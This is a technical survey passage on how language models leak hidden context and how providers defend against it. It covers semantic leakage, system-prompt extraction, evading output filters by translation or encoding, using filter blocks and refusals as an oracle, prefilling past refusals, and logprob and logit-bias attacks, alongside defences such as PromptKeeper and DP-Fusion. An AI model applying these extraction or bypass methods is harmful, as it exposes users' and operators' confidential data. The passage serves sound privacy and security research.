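A model's writing can also drift toward a secret. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant details in a prompt influenced the answers of 13 models, and called this semantic leakage. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Ari Holtzman and Peter West extended the idea to words a model has to hide.

The stories never contained the word itself, but many described things associated with it. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A second model read the stories and, with up to 20 guesses, named the exact word in 45 of 210 cases. The table shows, for three different instructions, how often the second model matched a given word to the right one of two stories. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A dash means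 the paper gives no result.

| Writer | No secrecy instruction | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 70% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | – | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 45% | 21% |

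The instruction not to reveal the word lowered the reader's accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, accuracy fell by 57 points, to below chance.

The stronger instruction pushed accuracy well below 50% for most models. Told to hide "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety. Such a story resembles the secret less than an unrelated story does, so the reader picks the wrong one. Reversing the reader's answers gives 91% accuracy for GPT-5.4. But the exact word became much harder to name, with only two successes in 210 cases.

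Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories could also reveal a secret by omission, as with the missing number. Under the stronger instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was. But when the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Someone who knows that the model usually chooses a lighthouse could guess the secret from its absence.

Holtzman and West also tried telling the model to think about a decoy word instead of the secret. With Llama 4, recognition of the real secret dropped to 51%, and the decoy became recognisable 71% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a partial shift, with recognition of the real secret falling by 16 to 19 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none. In 75 trials where the reader could guess freely, it named the real word 12 times and the decoy nine times, but never both for the same story.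 Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one idea at a time. With so few successes, however, there would be no overlap by chance about one time in five.

Leakage also depended on how much the text could vary. Short jokes revealed nothing, because models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Essays revealed the secret only for Llama 4. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same limit when they asked Qwen3-8B for numbers between 1 and 10. The model gave nearly identical lists for every PIN, and their attack did no better than chance.

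### Why secrecy instructions can help or hurt

The studies seem to disagree about secrecy instructions. In stories, an instruction not to reveal the word usually reduced the leak. In lists of numbers, more emphatic instructions increased it for some models. Bhardwaj and colleagues also used lists of numbers, but found that more emphatic instructions reduced the leak. They tried to tell from a single list which of four PINs was in the prompt, or whether there was none, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was 79% with a plain instruction not to reveal the PIN. It fell to 60% when they told the model not to let the PIN affect the numbers, to 50% when they told it to act as if there were no PIN, and to 44% when they warned it of an audit for leaks.

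Holtzman and West compared an instruction with no instruction, while Fairoze and colleagues compared weaker instructions with stronger ones. The two studies also used different kinds of reader. A trained decoder can use any regular change in the text, whether it makes the text more like the secret or less, but an untrained reader relies on resemblance to the secret and is misled when the model avoids it.

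Most of these results would fit an explanation in which a secret draws the model's output toward it, an instruction pushes the output away, and the leak grows with the output's distance from neutral in either direction. A mild instruction would then reduce the leak by bringing the output closer to neutral, while a strong one would push it far past neutral and increase the leak again. GPT-5.4's stories fit this pattern, going from 49 points above chance with no instruction to 8 below with a mild one and 41 below with a strong one. In the number experiments, the short instruction may have left Claude Opus 4.6 close to neutral, and the formal policy may have pushed it well past.

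An instruction's content probably matters as well as its force. The formal policy repeatedly forbids the model to output the value in any form, which encourages the model to avoid it. Two of the instructions that worked for Bhardwaj and colleagues ask for output that doesn't depend on the PIN, which is closer to what secrecy requires. But they tested these wordings only on a model with 8 billion parameters, and a large commercial model may respond differently.

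Research on forbidden words confirms that the same instruction can make a word less likely or more likely. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use the obvious one-word answer to a question. This usually made the word less likely, but it made the word more likely in 13% of the cases where the model complied and in 27% of those where it used the word anyway. According to *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a concept that a model has to suppress is harder to detect in its internal state than one it may mention freely, but much easier to detect than one that is absent from the prompt.

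*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that forbidding a word makes it more likely. Its main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text. Any recently mentioned word might show the same pattern, so the measure doesn't isolate the effect of the prohibition.

To test this explanation directly, researchers could give the same models the same secrets, vary the instructions from none to strong, and have the models write both lists and stories. They would measure the direction of each change and train a new decoder for each wording. If the explanation is right, the leak should first shrink and then grow as the instructions become stronger.

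Such a test would also need to examine each secret separately, because an instruction that looks neutral on average may still leave most individual secrets exposed. GPT-5.4's score of 42% looks almost neutral, but it averages words such as "entropy", which the reader matched correctly every time, and "copper", which it matched correctly only 4% of the time.

### What the attacker needs to know

The decoders of Fairoze and colleagues produce a fixed number of digits, so the attacker must know how long the secret is. This is easy for a PIN or a Social Security number but not for an arbitrary password.

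The researchers also assume that the system prompt identifies the specific value to protect. They expect that a general request for discretion would not cause a leak in the text, because it gives the model no particular value to avoid. Their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest an exception. The model leaked the PIN from a notes file whose only instruction was to treat everything in it as confidential, perhaps because a number labelled as a PIN is recognisably sensitive.

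To train a decoder for a particular model, the attacker needs thousands of answers from that model's public version. For Claude Opus 4.6, these cost about $130 for two-digit secrets and $5,000 for the best four-digit method. The decoder then works against every user of that model, even if the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of the victim's system prompt. Decoders also work to some extent on other models. The one for Gemini 3.1 Pro left 4.9 bits of uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6's two-digit secrets, compared with 4.2 bits for a decoder trained on Claude and 6.64 bits with no information. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that a weaker substitute model can be enough to infer hidden context from a stronger model's ordinary answers, with success rates of up to 80% for models that process images.

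Finally, the attacker needs a list of possible secrets. They can make one when the secret is one of ten digits, 15 stored facts or two words, but not when it is a paragraph of private text. The text-based inverters described earlier can reconstruct such passages without a list, but only where the hidden text visibly affects the answer.

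## What output filters miss

An output filter is software that checks a model's answer before the user sees it, and blocks, edits or replaces an answer that breaks a rule. Filters are good at stopping a model from repeating a secret verbatim. They do little about a number the model never outputs or a story that drifts towards a hidden word, because no single answer contains anything to block. What a filter does to an answer can also leak information. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this leak to recover about 90% of a set of secret keys that were not in the model's training data.

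### What each kind of filter checks

| Filter | What it checks | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The finished text, against forbidden strings | Exact copies | Near copies, translations, encodings |
| Classifier or model judge | The meaning of the finished text | Paraphrases and open hints | Statistical traces |
| Token removal | Each next token, before it joins the answer | Every sequence on its list | Near copies, and traces in the other tokens' scores |

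In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offered a filter that withheld suggestions matching roughly 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested it in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), using a well-known square-root routine from the game Quake. Copilot withheld the routine when they began it in its original form, but produced it when the variable names were in French or when every line was a comment. Sometimes the model's own errors in spelling or spacing let memorised text past the filter.

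Blocklists protect random passwords better than prose, because translation changes prose but leaves a password intact. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) hid a 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, extracted the code from 296 of them. The researchers counted only exact copies as successes, so a simple string check outside the model would have blocked all of these answers. An attacker who met such a check would probably ask for the code in pieces or in an encoding, and the blocklist would have to anticipate those forms.

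Even a much stricter blocklist can leave enough evidence to identify a secret. Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every list of random numbers that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number differing from it in one digit. In a test with four PINs, accuracy from a single list fell only from 77% to just above 73%. With about 20 filtered lists per PIN and a copy of the model, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities. In smaller tests on two other models, they identified one of six PINs on one model and none of six on the other.

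A model judge can catch a paraphrase that a blocklist misses, but it still looks for what the text states or implies, which is why the judge in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* found so few of the leaked memories. Another method, which needs less computation, converts the answer and the hidden prompt into vectors and blocks the answer if they are close. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) found in *PromptKeeper* that a French translation of an English prompt could pass such a filter, because the model that produced the vectors was trained mainly on English.

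*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only when an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. The rule "Never output this code" meets that condition. But when 47 is missing from hundreds of lists, no single list breaks a rule, so even a perfect filter of this kind would pass them all. The proof doesn't show how often real filters fail.

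Token removal acts earlier, while the model is generating text. Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree, which checks at each step whether the next token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, it sets that token's probability to zero, and the model picks another. MemFree stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that always detects a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't stored. For an 800-gigabyte training collection, a table of the repeated sequences took up 1.6 gigabytes.

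The filter blocks every ten-token sequence in the table, but the model can still output the first nine tokens of one. It may replace the tenth with a near-equivalent, such as "&" for "and", and carry on copying. In tests on passages that GPT-Neo models had probably memorised, the BLEU score between the filtered output and the original was around 60 out of 100 for all model sizes.

### The answers nobody checked

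All these filters check only the tokens selected for the answer. In the medical example, a blocklist containing "Maria" passes the reply "Sorry, I can't share that record". If the interface returns the top five logprobs with the reply, the user can still see the name among them.

The provider could also scan the returned lists. This would catch "Maria", but each list shows only the alternatives at one point in the refusal. The record's second word may become likely only after "Maria", which the refusal doesn't contain, so the scan could miss it. Deleting the name from the list also leaves the other scores unchanged, and these may still leak information because they come from the same hidden state.

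### The hole left by a mask

The usual way to remove a token is to set its logit to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives the token a probability of zero. vLLM, a program for running language models, does this for banned words in its *logits process* source code.

Masking "Maria" removes its probability of 0.02, so the software divides the remaining probabilities by 0.98 to make them add up to one. This raises "Sorry" from 0.900 to 0.918 and "Please" from 0.0150 to 0.0153. The name can no longer appear in the text or in a list of the most likely tokens.

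However, an unmasked softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so anyone who sees the full distribution can pick out "Maria" as the only token at zero. Logit bias also exposes the mask, because an average token in the deep tail reaches first place with a bias of about 16, while no finite bias can lift "Maria" there. A user with a list of 1,000 possible names could find the masked one by checking which name never reaches first place, however large the bias.

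The hole identifies the patient only because the mask depends on the patient. If the provider masked all 1,000 names for everyone, the hole would be the same in every conversation and would reveal nothing, but the assistant could never write any of them.

Masking can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the masked token in the returned logprobs. According to *How to get probs directly*, a thread on vLLM's user forum, one version of vLLM took its logprobs from the model's raw output, before any later processing. A masked "Maria" would then be missing from the text but still appear in the returned list with a probability of 0.02. The thread mentions plans to support values adjusted for that processing.

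### Replacing probabilities instead of hiding them

The provider can avoid the hole by giving "Maria" the probability it would have had without the secret. This requires running the model a second time with the patient's name blanked out. If the 0.02 then spreads evenly over the 1,000 possible names, each gets 0.00002.

Replacing only the entry for "Maria" isn't enough. In the original run, the other names each have a probability of about 0.00000008, so "Maria" would still be about 250 times as likely as any of them. The provider has to replace the whole distribution. Doing so hides the name completely, but also stops the model from using it for any legitimate purpose.

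Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, propose a compromise that blends the two distributions:

p = λ · p(with secret) + (1 − λ) · p(without secret)

At each step, the software chooses the largest λ that keeps the blend p within a fixed distance of q, the distribution without the secret. The main condition is

log Σᵢ pᵢ² / qᵢ ≤ limit

and the same must hold with p and q exchanged. In the medical example, a limit of 0.01, the strictest in their main experiments, gives a λ of about 0.022.

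| Treatment | "Sorry" | "Maria" | Each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.02 | 0.00000008 |
| Mask "Maria" | 0.918 | 0 | 0.00000008 |
| Replace only "Maria" | 0.918 | 0.00002 | 0.00000008 |
| Replace the whole distribution | 0.900 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Blend with a limit of 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.00047 | 0.00002 |

With the blend, about one answer in 2,100 starts with "Maria", instead of one in 50. But a user who could read the blended probabilities would see that "Maria" is 24 times as likely as any other name. The method protects sampled text, and Thareja and colleagues assume that the attacker sees no probabilities.

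In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model paraphrased cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An attacker with knowledge of the model had to pick the real names, dates or case numbers from five candidate sets, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity measures how badly the protected model predicts the original document, and a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction.

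| Protection | Attack success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 1.03 |
| Private details removed beforehand | 28% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 26% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 29% | 1.43 |
| 10% model, 90% equal probability for every token | 16% | 14.15 |
| 90% model, 10% equal probability for every token | 66% | 3.96 |

The last two rows show why the choice of replacement matters. Equal probabilities don't depend on the secret either, but they ruin the text long before they protect the secret.

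DP-Fusion protects private details far better than no defence, but hardly better than deleting them first. A model judge picked its paraphrases over those of the redacted documents only 45 to 56% of the time. Even at its strictest, the formal guarantee would allow the private details to make some outputs almost nine million times more likely, so the measured attacks are better evidence of protection than the proof. The method needs an extra run of the model for each group of private details, and it protects only details that someone has labelled.

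Training data can be protected with less loss of accuracy. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) combines several models fine-tuned on private text and adds noise according to how much they disagree. This method predicted the next token correctly 30.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% without protection and 24.4% for a public model. An attacker trying to tell whether a text was in the private data could be right at most 73% of the time.

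Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the logits of only the 22 number tokens in their model's vocabulary. Exact recovery fell from four of six PINs to one with moderate noise, which raised perplexity on ordinary text by 6%, and to none with strong noise, which raised it by 24%. Six PINs are too few to establish how well this works, and the noisy runs also used model weights stored at lower precision than in the clean run.

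### When blocking confirms a guess

Debenedetti and colleagues observed that if a filter blocks every sequence from the training data, any sequence that does appear can't be in that data. An attacker can also test whether a particular text is in the data by making the model so likely to output it that only the filter would stop it. If the text still doesn't appear, it is almost certainly in the training data.

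Researchers estimated when Copilot's training data was collected by checking which code its filter blocked. The filter blocked some of the code that programmers had added to a popular project before October 2021, but none of the code added later, so the data collection had probably ended around that month.

Researchers put 1,000 secret keys in a filter for GPT-Neo models and guessed each key one token at a time. Each test of a possible next token was more than 99.9% accurate. With over 10,000 possible tokens, several wrong candidates could still pass, but these soon led to dead ends. The attack took an average of about 340,000 queries and worked equally well on models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as expected if the filter was the source of the leak. Training the model with differential privacy would not have helped, because the filter held its own exact copy of the keys.

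Seeing only whether a filter blocked an answer can give a user one bit of information. Suppose the medical assistant's filter blocks any answer containing the patient's name, and the user can get the assistant to write lists of names. A list of 500 of the 1,000 candidates halves the possibilities whether or not the filter blocks it. By halving the remaining candidates each time, the user can identify "Maria" in ten replies. Without a filter, the user would need 228 samples for a 99% chance of seeing her name.

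Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a hidden prompt that limited email drafts to 100 words. Their test filter returned nothing when it detected a leak. When they had the model repeat sentences that stated limits between 20 and 200 words, the filter blocked only the sentences with limits close to 100.

When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the answer and, rather than refusing, generates another from a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only generic instructions. With this defense, the model repeated every sentence, including the one with the correct limit, so the user could no longer tell which guess was right.

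A model's own refusals can leak information, as a filter's can. Serpa and colleagues found that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro often refused to repeat a list that contained a fragment of its secret code. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes of 16 letters and digits, but an attacker would need at most 992 guesses if refusals reliably confirmed one character at a time.

The filter's rules can leak as well. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a filter from its visible decisions, concentrating on cases where the copy's decisions differed from the filter's. An attacker could use such a copy to look for gaps without alerting the provider.

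### Using the probabilities for defence

Unlike an attacker, the provider knows the hidden prompt and can read every probability. PromptKeeper uses both to calculate the average logprob of an answer's tokens given that prompt, then checks whether the result is more typical of answers written with the prompt or without it. The model produces these logprobs anyway, so the check takes almost no extra computation.

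Jiang and colleagues tested it on 79 system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. They tried to recover each prompt by asking for it directly and by using output2prompt, the text-based inverter described earlier. The table shows the BLEU score of the recovered prompts. The last column is the score when the model had no system prompt to leak.

| Model and attack | No defence | PromptKeeper | No system prompt |
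|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct requests | 31.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, output2prompt | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B, direct requests | 30.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B, output2prompt | 8.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

PromptKeeper stopped nearly all the direct copying, while an added instruction not to reveal the prompt barely changed the scores. PromptKeeper was less effective against output2prompt, and on Mistral it removed less than half of the leak. An average over a whole answer can easily miss a faint trace of the prompt. By design, PromptKeeper's test also lets through about 5% of the answers it should catch. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one of these answers through in 14 tries.

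A filter could also examine answers that the model might have given. Finding "Maria" by sampling could take hundreds of extra answers. The one-pass calculation that Hayes and colleagues used for memorised text takes much less computation. In the medical example, it shows that the record's first ten tokens have an 82% chance of appearing at least once in 100 requests. The provider could find this out before any user sees the record.

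Nobody seems to have published a test of a filter that samples several answers to look for hidden text. The closest evidence is the detector in *The Model's Tell*, which could usually distinguish attacks from ordinary questions before the model answered. Any such check would also need a response like PromptKeeper's, because a refusal that depends on the secret gives the attacker another bit of information.

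## Restricting access to token probabilities

A text filter doesn't stop a user from reading "Maria" in the list of logprobs that comes with a refusal. The simplest fix is to stop returning the list, as OpenAI has done for GPT-6 Astra and Google for its Gemini 3 models. A user can then no longer read the name from a single request, but can still find it by sampling repeatedly. Removing the list also doesn't protect secrets that leak through ordinary text.

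These limits apply to whoever sends requests to the provider. In the medical example, the hospital sends them, and it already has the patient's record. A visitor to the hospital's website sees only what the hospital's software passes on, so the hospital can withhold logprobs even if the provider returns them. A provider's limits mainly protect what it wants to hide from its customers, such as training data and the model's internal structure. They also matter when a company sells access to an assistant with a hidden prompt and lets its customers change the model's settings.

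### What OpenAI and Google return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* interface lets developers request up to 20 logprobs per token and add a bias between −100 and 100 to chosen logits, but not every model supports every setting. On recent models, logprobs depend on the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model returned logprobs only when the effort was "none", the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't turn reasoning off, so they never return logprobs.

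| Model | Logprobs per token | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Up to 20 | Adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | Up to 20 | Adjustable |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Not adjustable |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | Custom values have no effect |

Google has changed its policy several times. In July 2025 it promoted logprobs as a new feature, with up to 20 alternatives per step. That October, users in the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that the feature had stopped working on Gemini 2.5. In 2026 it also stopped working overnight on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*.

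J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash was returning logprobs again by August 2026. According to a reply in that thread, their absence from all Gemini 3 models is intended. In September, Google limited Gemini 2.5 to customers who had already used it, so new customers can't get logprobs from either generation. Google's *GenerationConfig*, the list of settings for its cloud interface, had no logit bias setting in March 2026.

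Anthropic's interface offered neither logprobs nor logit bias in 2025. With open-source programs, the operator decides what access to allow. For example, vLLM returned at most 20 logprobs by default in 2025, but the operator could raise the limit to the whole vocabulary.

Finlayson and colleagues presume that providers have withdrawn token probabilities to prevent parameter theft and prompt inversion. Reasoning models may be another factor in that decision. A reasoning model has often settled on an answer before it writes the first visible word, so the probabilities for that word would reveal little about the model's uncertainty. They could also leak information about the reasoning, which is hidden text in the model's context.

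### The change of March 2024

In March 2024, after Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI stopped applying the user's logit bias to the logprobs it returned. In the medical example, the top five would now be "Sorry", "I", "Maria", "Please" and "Sure", no matter which tokens the user had raised. Bisection still works, but it takes many more requests than the blocked method.

To separate the two features safely, the provider must also withhold the logprob of any output token that falls outside the normal list. Otherwise, a user could use a large bias to force the model to output any token, then read that token's unbiased logprob, all in a single request.

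The change also broke research code. For example, experiments on whether OpenAI's models could infer a writer's gender or sexuality from an essay had used the bias to read the scores of labels outside the top few.

### What each limit stops

**Shorter lists.** Cutting the list to two tokens would hide "Maria", which ranks third. Cutting it from 20 to eight would hide less, because in Chen and Shokri's tests on memorised text, most of the true tokens that missed first place were still in the top eight. Shorter lists make almost no difference to an inverter that reads a single step, since ten probabilities were no more useful than one in tests by Morris and colleagues. They would cause problems for customers who sort text into many categories, because a list of five can't show the scores of twelve labels.

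If "Maria" opens one answer in fifty, removing the list of logprobs raises the average number of requests needed to see the name from one to about 50. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, adaptive attacks needed about ten times as many queries without logits as with them. Counting requests can overstate the protection, because OpenAI's interface can generate up to 128 answers per request. A single request for 128 answers has a 92% chance of showing "Maria".

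Without token probabilities, honest users also have to sample. Suppose a classifier is right about 97% of the time, and a customer tries to estimate that figure by asking the same question 100 times. The typical error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or 1.7 percentage points. The customer has to pay for 100 answers to get a rough version of a number that used to come with one. The estimate also measures only how consistently the model gives an answer, which may differ from how often it is correct.

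**Removing logit bias** stops users from measuring the probabilities of very unlikely tokens by bisection or raising an unlikely token to first place. They can still read any logprobs the interface returns. Customers also lose a simple way to ban words or restrict an answer to a few labels.

Structured output, which forces an answer to fit a format the customer defines, can replace some of these uses, but it can also bring back part of the leak. Suppose a format allows only the 1,000 candidate names as the first token, and the software removes every other token, including "Sorry", before sampling. "Maria" has a probability of 0.02 and the other 999 names together have about 0.00008, so the answer is "Maria" more than 99% of the time. This assumes the format doesn't change the model's scores, which it may do in practice. Providers that remove logit bias therefore also need to check their other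 controls over permitted tokens.

**Rounding and noise.** Small distortions protect details of the model better than they protect a secret word. Random noise prevents a user from identifying the number format from 20 logprobs, and coarse rounding makes it harder to reconstruct the deep tail. But rounding to the nearest whole number only changes the logprob of "Maria" from −3.9 to −4 and those of the other names from about −16.3 to −16, so "Maria" is still easy to distinguish.

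Noise large enough to close that gap would make the scores useless for setting confidence thresholds. An attacker can also average out noise that changes with every request by sending the same request many times. If the noise typically shifts a logprob by 0.5, the average of 100 replies is off by only about 0.05. A provider can prevent this by adding the same noise whenever someone repeats a request, although an attacker could try slightly different requests instead.

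**Fixed sampling settings.** Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports that the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. Google deprecated these settings for the Gemini API in July 2026. When a model ignores these settings, users can't raise the temperature to make rare tokens appear more often, or set it to zero to make bisection reliable.

If such an interface still offered logit bias, a user could still measure a gap, but more slowly. The user could add a bias that makes "Maria" and "Sorry" about equally likely and count how often each appears. The typical error in the gap would be about 2/√n after n answers, so reducing it to 0.1 would take 400 answers. Under greedy decoding, eight requests give a slightly smaller error. Customers of such an interface would have less control over variety and get less repeatable results.

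Some interfaces let a developer write the start of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Gemini 3.6 Flash blocks this by returning an error if the last turn in a request belongs to the model. With prefilling, an attacker can start the answer with "Maria" to get past the refusal, and the rest of the record is then likely to follow. Blocking it also removes a convenient way for customers to set the format of an answer.

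**Rate limits and monitoring.** A limit on requests works best against attacks that need many of them:

| Goal | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---|
| Read "Maria" from a list of logprobs | 1 |
| See "Maria" with 99% probability by sampling one answer at a time | 228 |
| Measure GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary by bisection | 1.5 million |

Google once capped the number of Gemini requests with logprobs a user could make per day. One user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the cap after three calls, according to *Get logprobs at output token level*. The cap made the feature unusable for that customer, but an attacker could have read the name with one call.

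A provider can also look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of requests that differ only in the logit bias. OpenAI lets developers attach a stable, preferably scrambled, identifier for each of their users to help it detect misuse. But an attacker can spread requests over several accounts and train a decoder on the public version of a model before querying the deployment that holds the secret. Researchers who sample hundreds of answers to test unlearning may also look like attackers.

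### An early test, and the advice that followed

In 2023, Morris and colleagues tested temperature, top-k and top-p as defences against prompt inversion. They altered the probabilities from Llama 2 7B and gave the results to their inverter. The inverter worked best at a temperature of 1 and did worse at lower and higher values. With top-k or top-p, it needed almost the whole distribution to do well. In each case, they found a trade-off between protecting the prompt and preserving the model's normal output.

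The temperature result probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. At T = 0.5, the gap between the logprobs of "Sorry" and "Maria" doubles from 3.81 to 7.62. A user who knows the temperature can halve every gap and recover the original distribution, apart from rounding errors. An inverter trained at T = 1 could fail on the altered list simply because the list differs from its training data.

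Top-k and top-p remove scores, and no correction can restore them directly, but an attacker can still train an inverter on the shortened lists. Morris and colleagues trained one on the top 1,000 probabilities, and it scored more than half as well as one trained on all of them. A much shorter list would protect the prompt better but also change the generated text more.

Morris and colleagues concluded that the "only foolproof way" to protect a prompt was to return only text and set the temperature to zero. A user then learns nothing more by repeating the same request, and never sees a word that always ranks second or third. But their own extraction method uses only greedy text and logit bias, so the provider would also have to remove the logit bias option.

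Even without logit bias, a user can send different requests whose greedy answers may each depend on the secret in a different way. A four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, so 14 requests would be enough to identify it among the 10,000 possibilities if each answer ruled out half of the remaining PINs. Real answers are far less informative, but setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that an attacker will need any minimum number of requests.

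Later work on text-only leaks makes the word "foolproof" harder to defend. Suhail and colleagues' inverter often recovered much of a prompt from a single answer. Fairoze and colleagues identified two-digit secrets from lists of numbers, although their attack benefits from sampling several lists. With greedy decoding, the attacker would have to vary the requests instead. A model that repeats its hidden prompt when asked can do so at any temperature.

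The table below compares the main leaks under four levels of access. It assumes that logit bias doesn't affect the returned logprobs.

| Leak | 20 logprobs and logit bias | 20 logprobs | Sampled text | Greedy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word just below first place | One request | One request | Repeated requests | Hidden, unless another request brings it to first place |
| Scores in the deep tail | Measurable one by one | Mostly hidden | Too rare to measure | Hidden |
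| Details of the model | Hidden size, output layer and number format | Number format | Few | Few |
| Memorised text with one token in second place | Visible, and the user can select the token | Visible, but the user has to sample the token | Appears in some answers | Missing |
| A protected number that the model avoids | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Harder to detect |
| A hidden prompt that shapes the answer | Partly recoverable | Partly recoverable | Partly recoverable | Partly recoverable |

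Access limits thus work well against theft of the output layer and attacks on the deep tail. They only partly protect a word that nearly ranks first, and they do very little to protect a secret that affects what the model writes.

### Changing the distribution

A provider can instead make the probabilities depend less on the secret. Differential privacy gives this idea a formal limit. For every possible output y, it requires

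p(y | with secret) ≤ e^ε × p(y | without secret)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A small ε means that the output is almost equally likely with or without the secret. The limits for successive tokens add up, so a long answer gets a weaker guarantee than a short one.

Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, proposed a simple method that needs no retraining. At each step it mixes the model's distribution with equal probabilities for all V tokens:

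p′ᵢ = λpᵢ + (1 − λ)/V

Every token then has a probability of at least (1 − λ)/V and at most λ + (1 − λ)/V. The secret can therefore change a token's probability by a factor of at most 1 + λV/(1 − λ). With 128,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, that factor is about 14,000, even though 90% of the probability is noise. Reducing it to 2 would require λ below 0.00001, which would make the text almost entirely random.

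The guarantee describes the worst case, so measured protection can be better. In Thareja and colleagues' test on court documents, a mixture with 90% noise stopped the attack but also ruined the text. Their method, DP-Fusion, avoids this by replacing the noise with predictions the model makes when the private details are removed from its input.

Private decoding also has to be combined with limits on logprobs, because its guarantee covers the sampled token but not the distribution the token is drawn from. If λ is 0.1, the mixed probability of "Maria" is about 0.002007. A user who sees this number can subtract 0.9/128,000 and divide by 0.1 to recover the original 0.02.

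**DOMBA**, short for double model balancing, protects training data by combining two models. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici designed it in 2024 for organisations whose staff may each read only some of the documents. They divide the documents between two models according to access level, then combine the models' probabilities with an average that stays close to the smaller value, such as the harmonic mean:

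h(a, b) = 2ab/(a + b)

Suppose a hospital trains one model on cardiology records and another on oncology records. After the words "The patient in room 12 is", the cardiology model assigns "Maria" a probability of 0.40 and the oncology model assigns it 0.00002. The ordinary average of the two is 0.20, but the harmonic mean is 0.00004. For a common word to which the models assign 0.30 and 0.20, the harmonic mean is 0.24. The harmonic mean therefore keeps the probability high for words that both models predict, but makes it very low for a secret that only one of them has learned.

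The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller probability. The software then rescales the results to add up to one, which weakens this limit when the two models disagree about many tokens. Segal and colleagues reported that DOMBA was about as useful as models without protection. DOMBA requires training and running two models, and it fails if the same secret appears in both sets of documents. It also doesn't protect a record in the prompt, because both models would read it.

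### Removing the dependence on the secret

Refusal training rewards a high probability for "Sorry" but doesn't penalise scores that vary with the record. Developers could add such a penalty. They would run the model on the same request with two different records, s and s′, and reduce the difference between the results:

penalty = (1/V) Σᵢ [ log pᵢ(s) − log pᵢ(s′) ]²

If the penalty were zero for every pair of records, the logprobs at that step would reveal nothing about which record was in the prompt.

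If the probability of every token in the deep tail changed by 10%, this penalty would be about 0.01, while KL divergence would barely increase. Training with KL divergence could therefore hide the secret from someone who reads only the output text but leave it in the probabilities of the deep tail.

A model trained this way still has to use the record when a doctor is entitled to see it. The training would therefore have to teach the model to distinguish authorised from unauthorised requests, and the model could fail on requests unlike those it was trained on. Asking in the prompt for answers that don't depend on the record is easier but less reliable. When Bhardwaj and colleagues told a model to act as if there were no PIN, the leak shrank but did not disappear.

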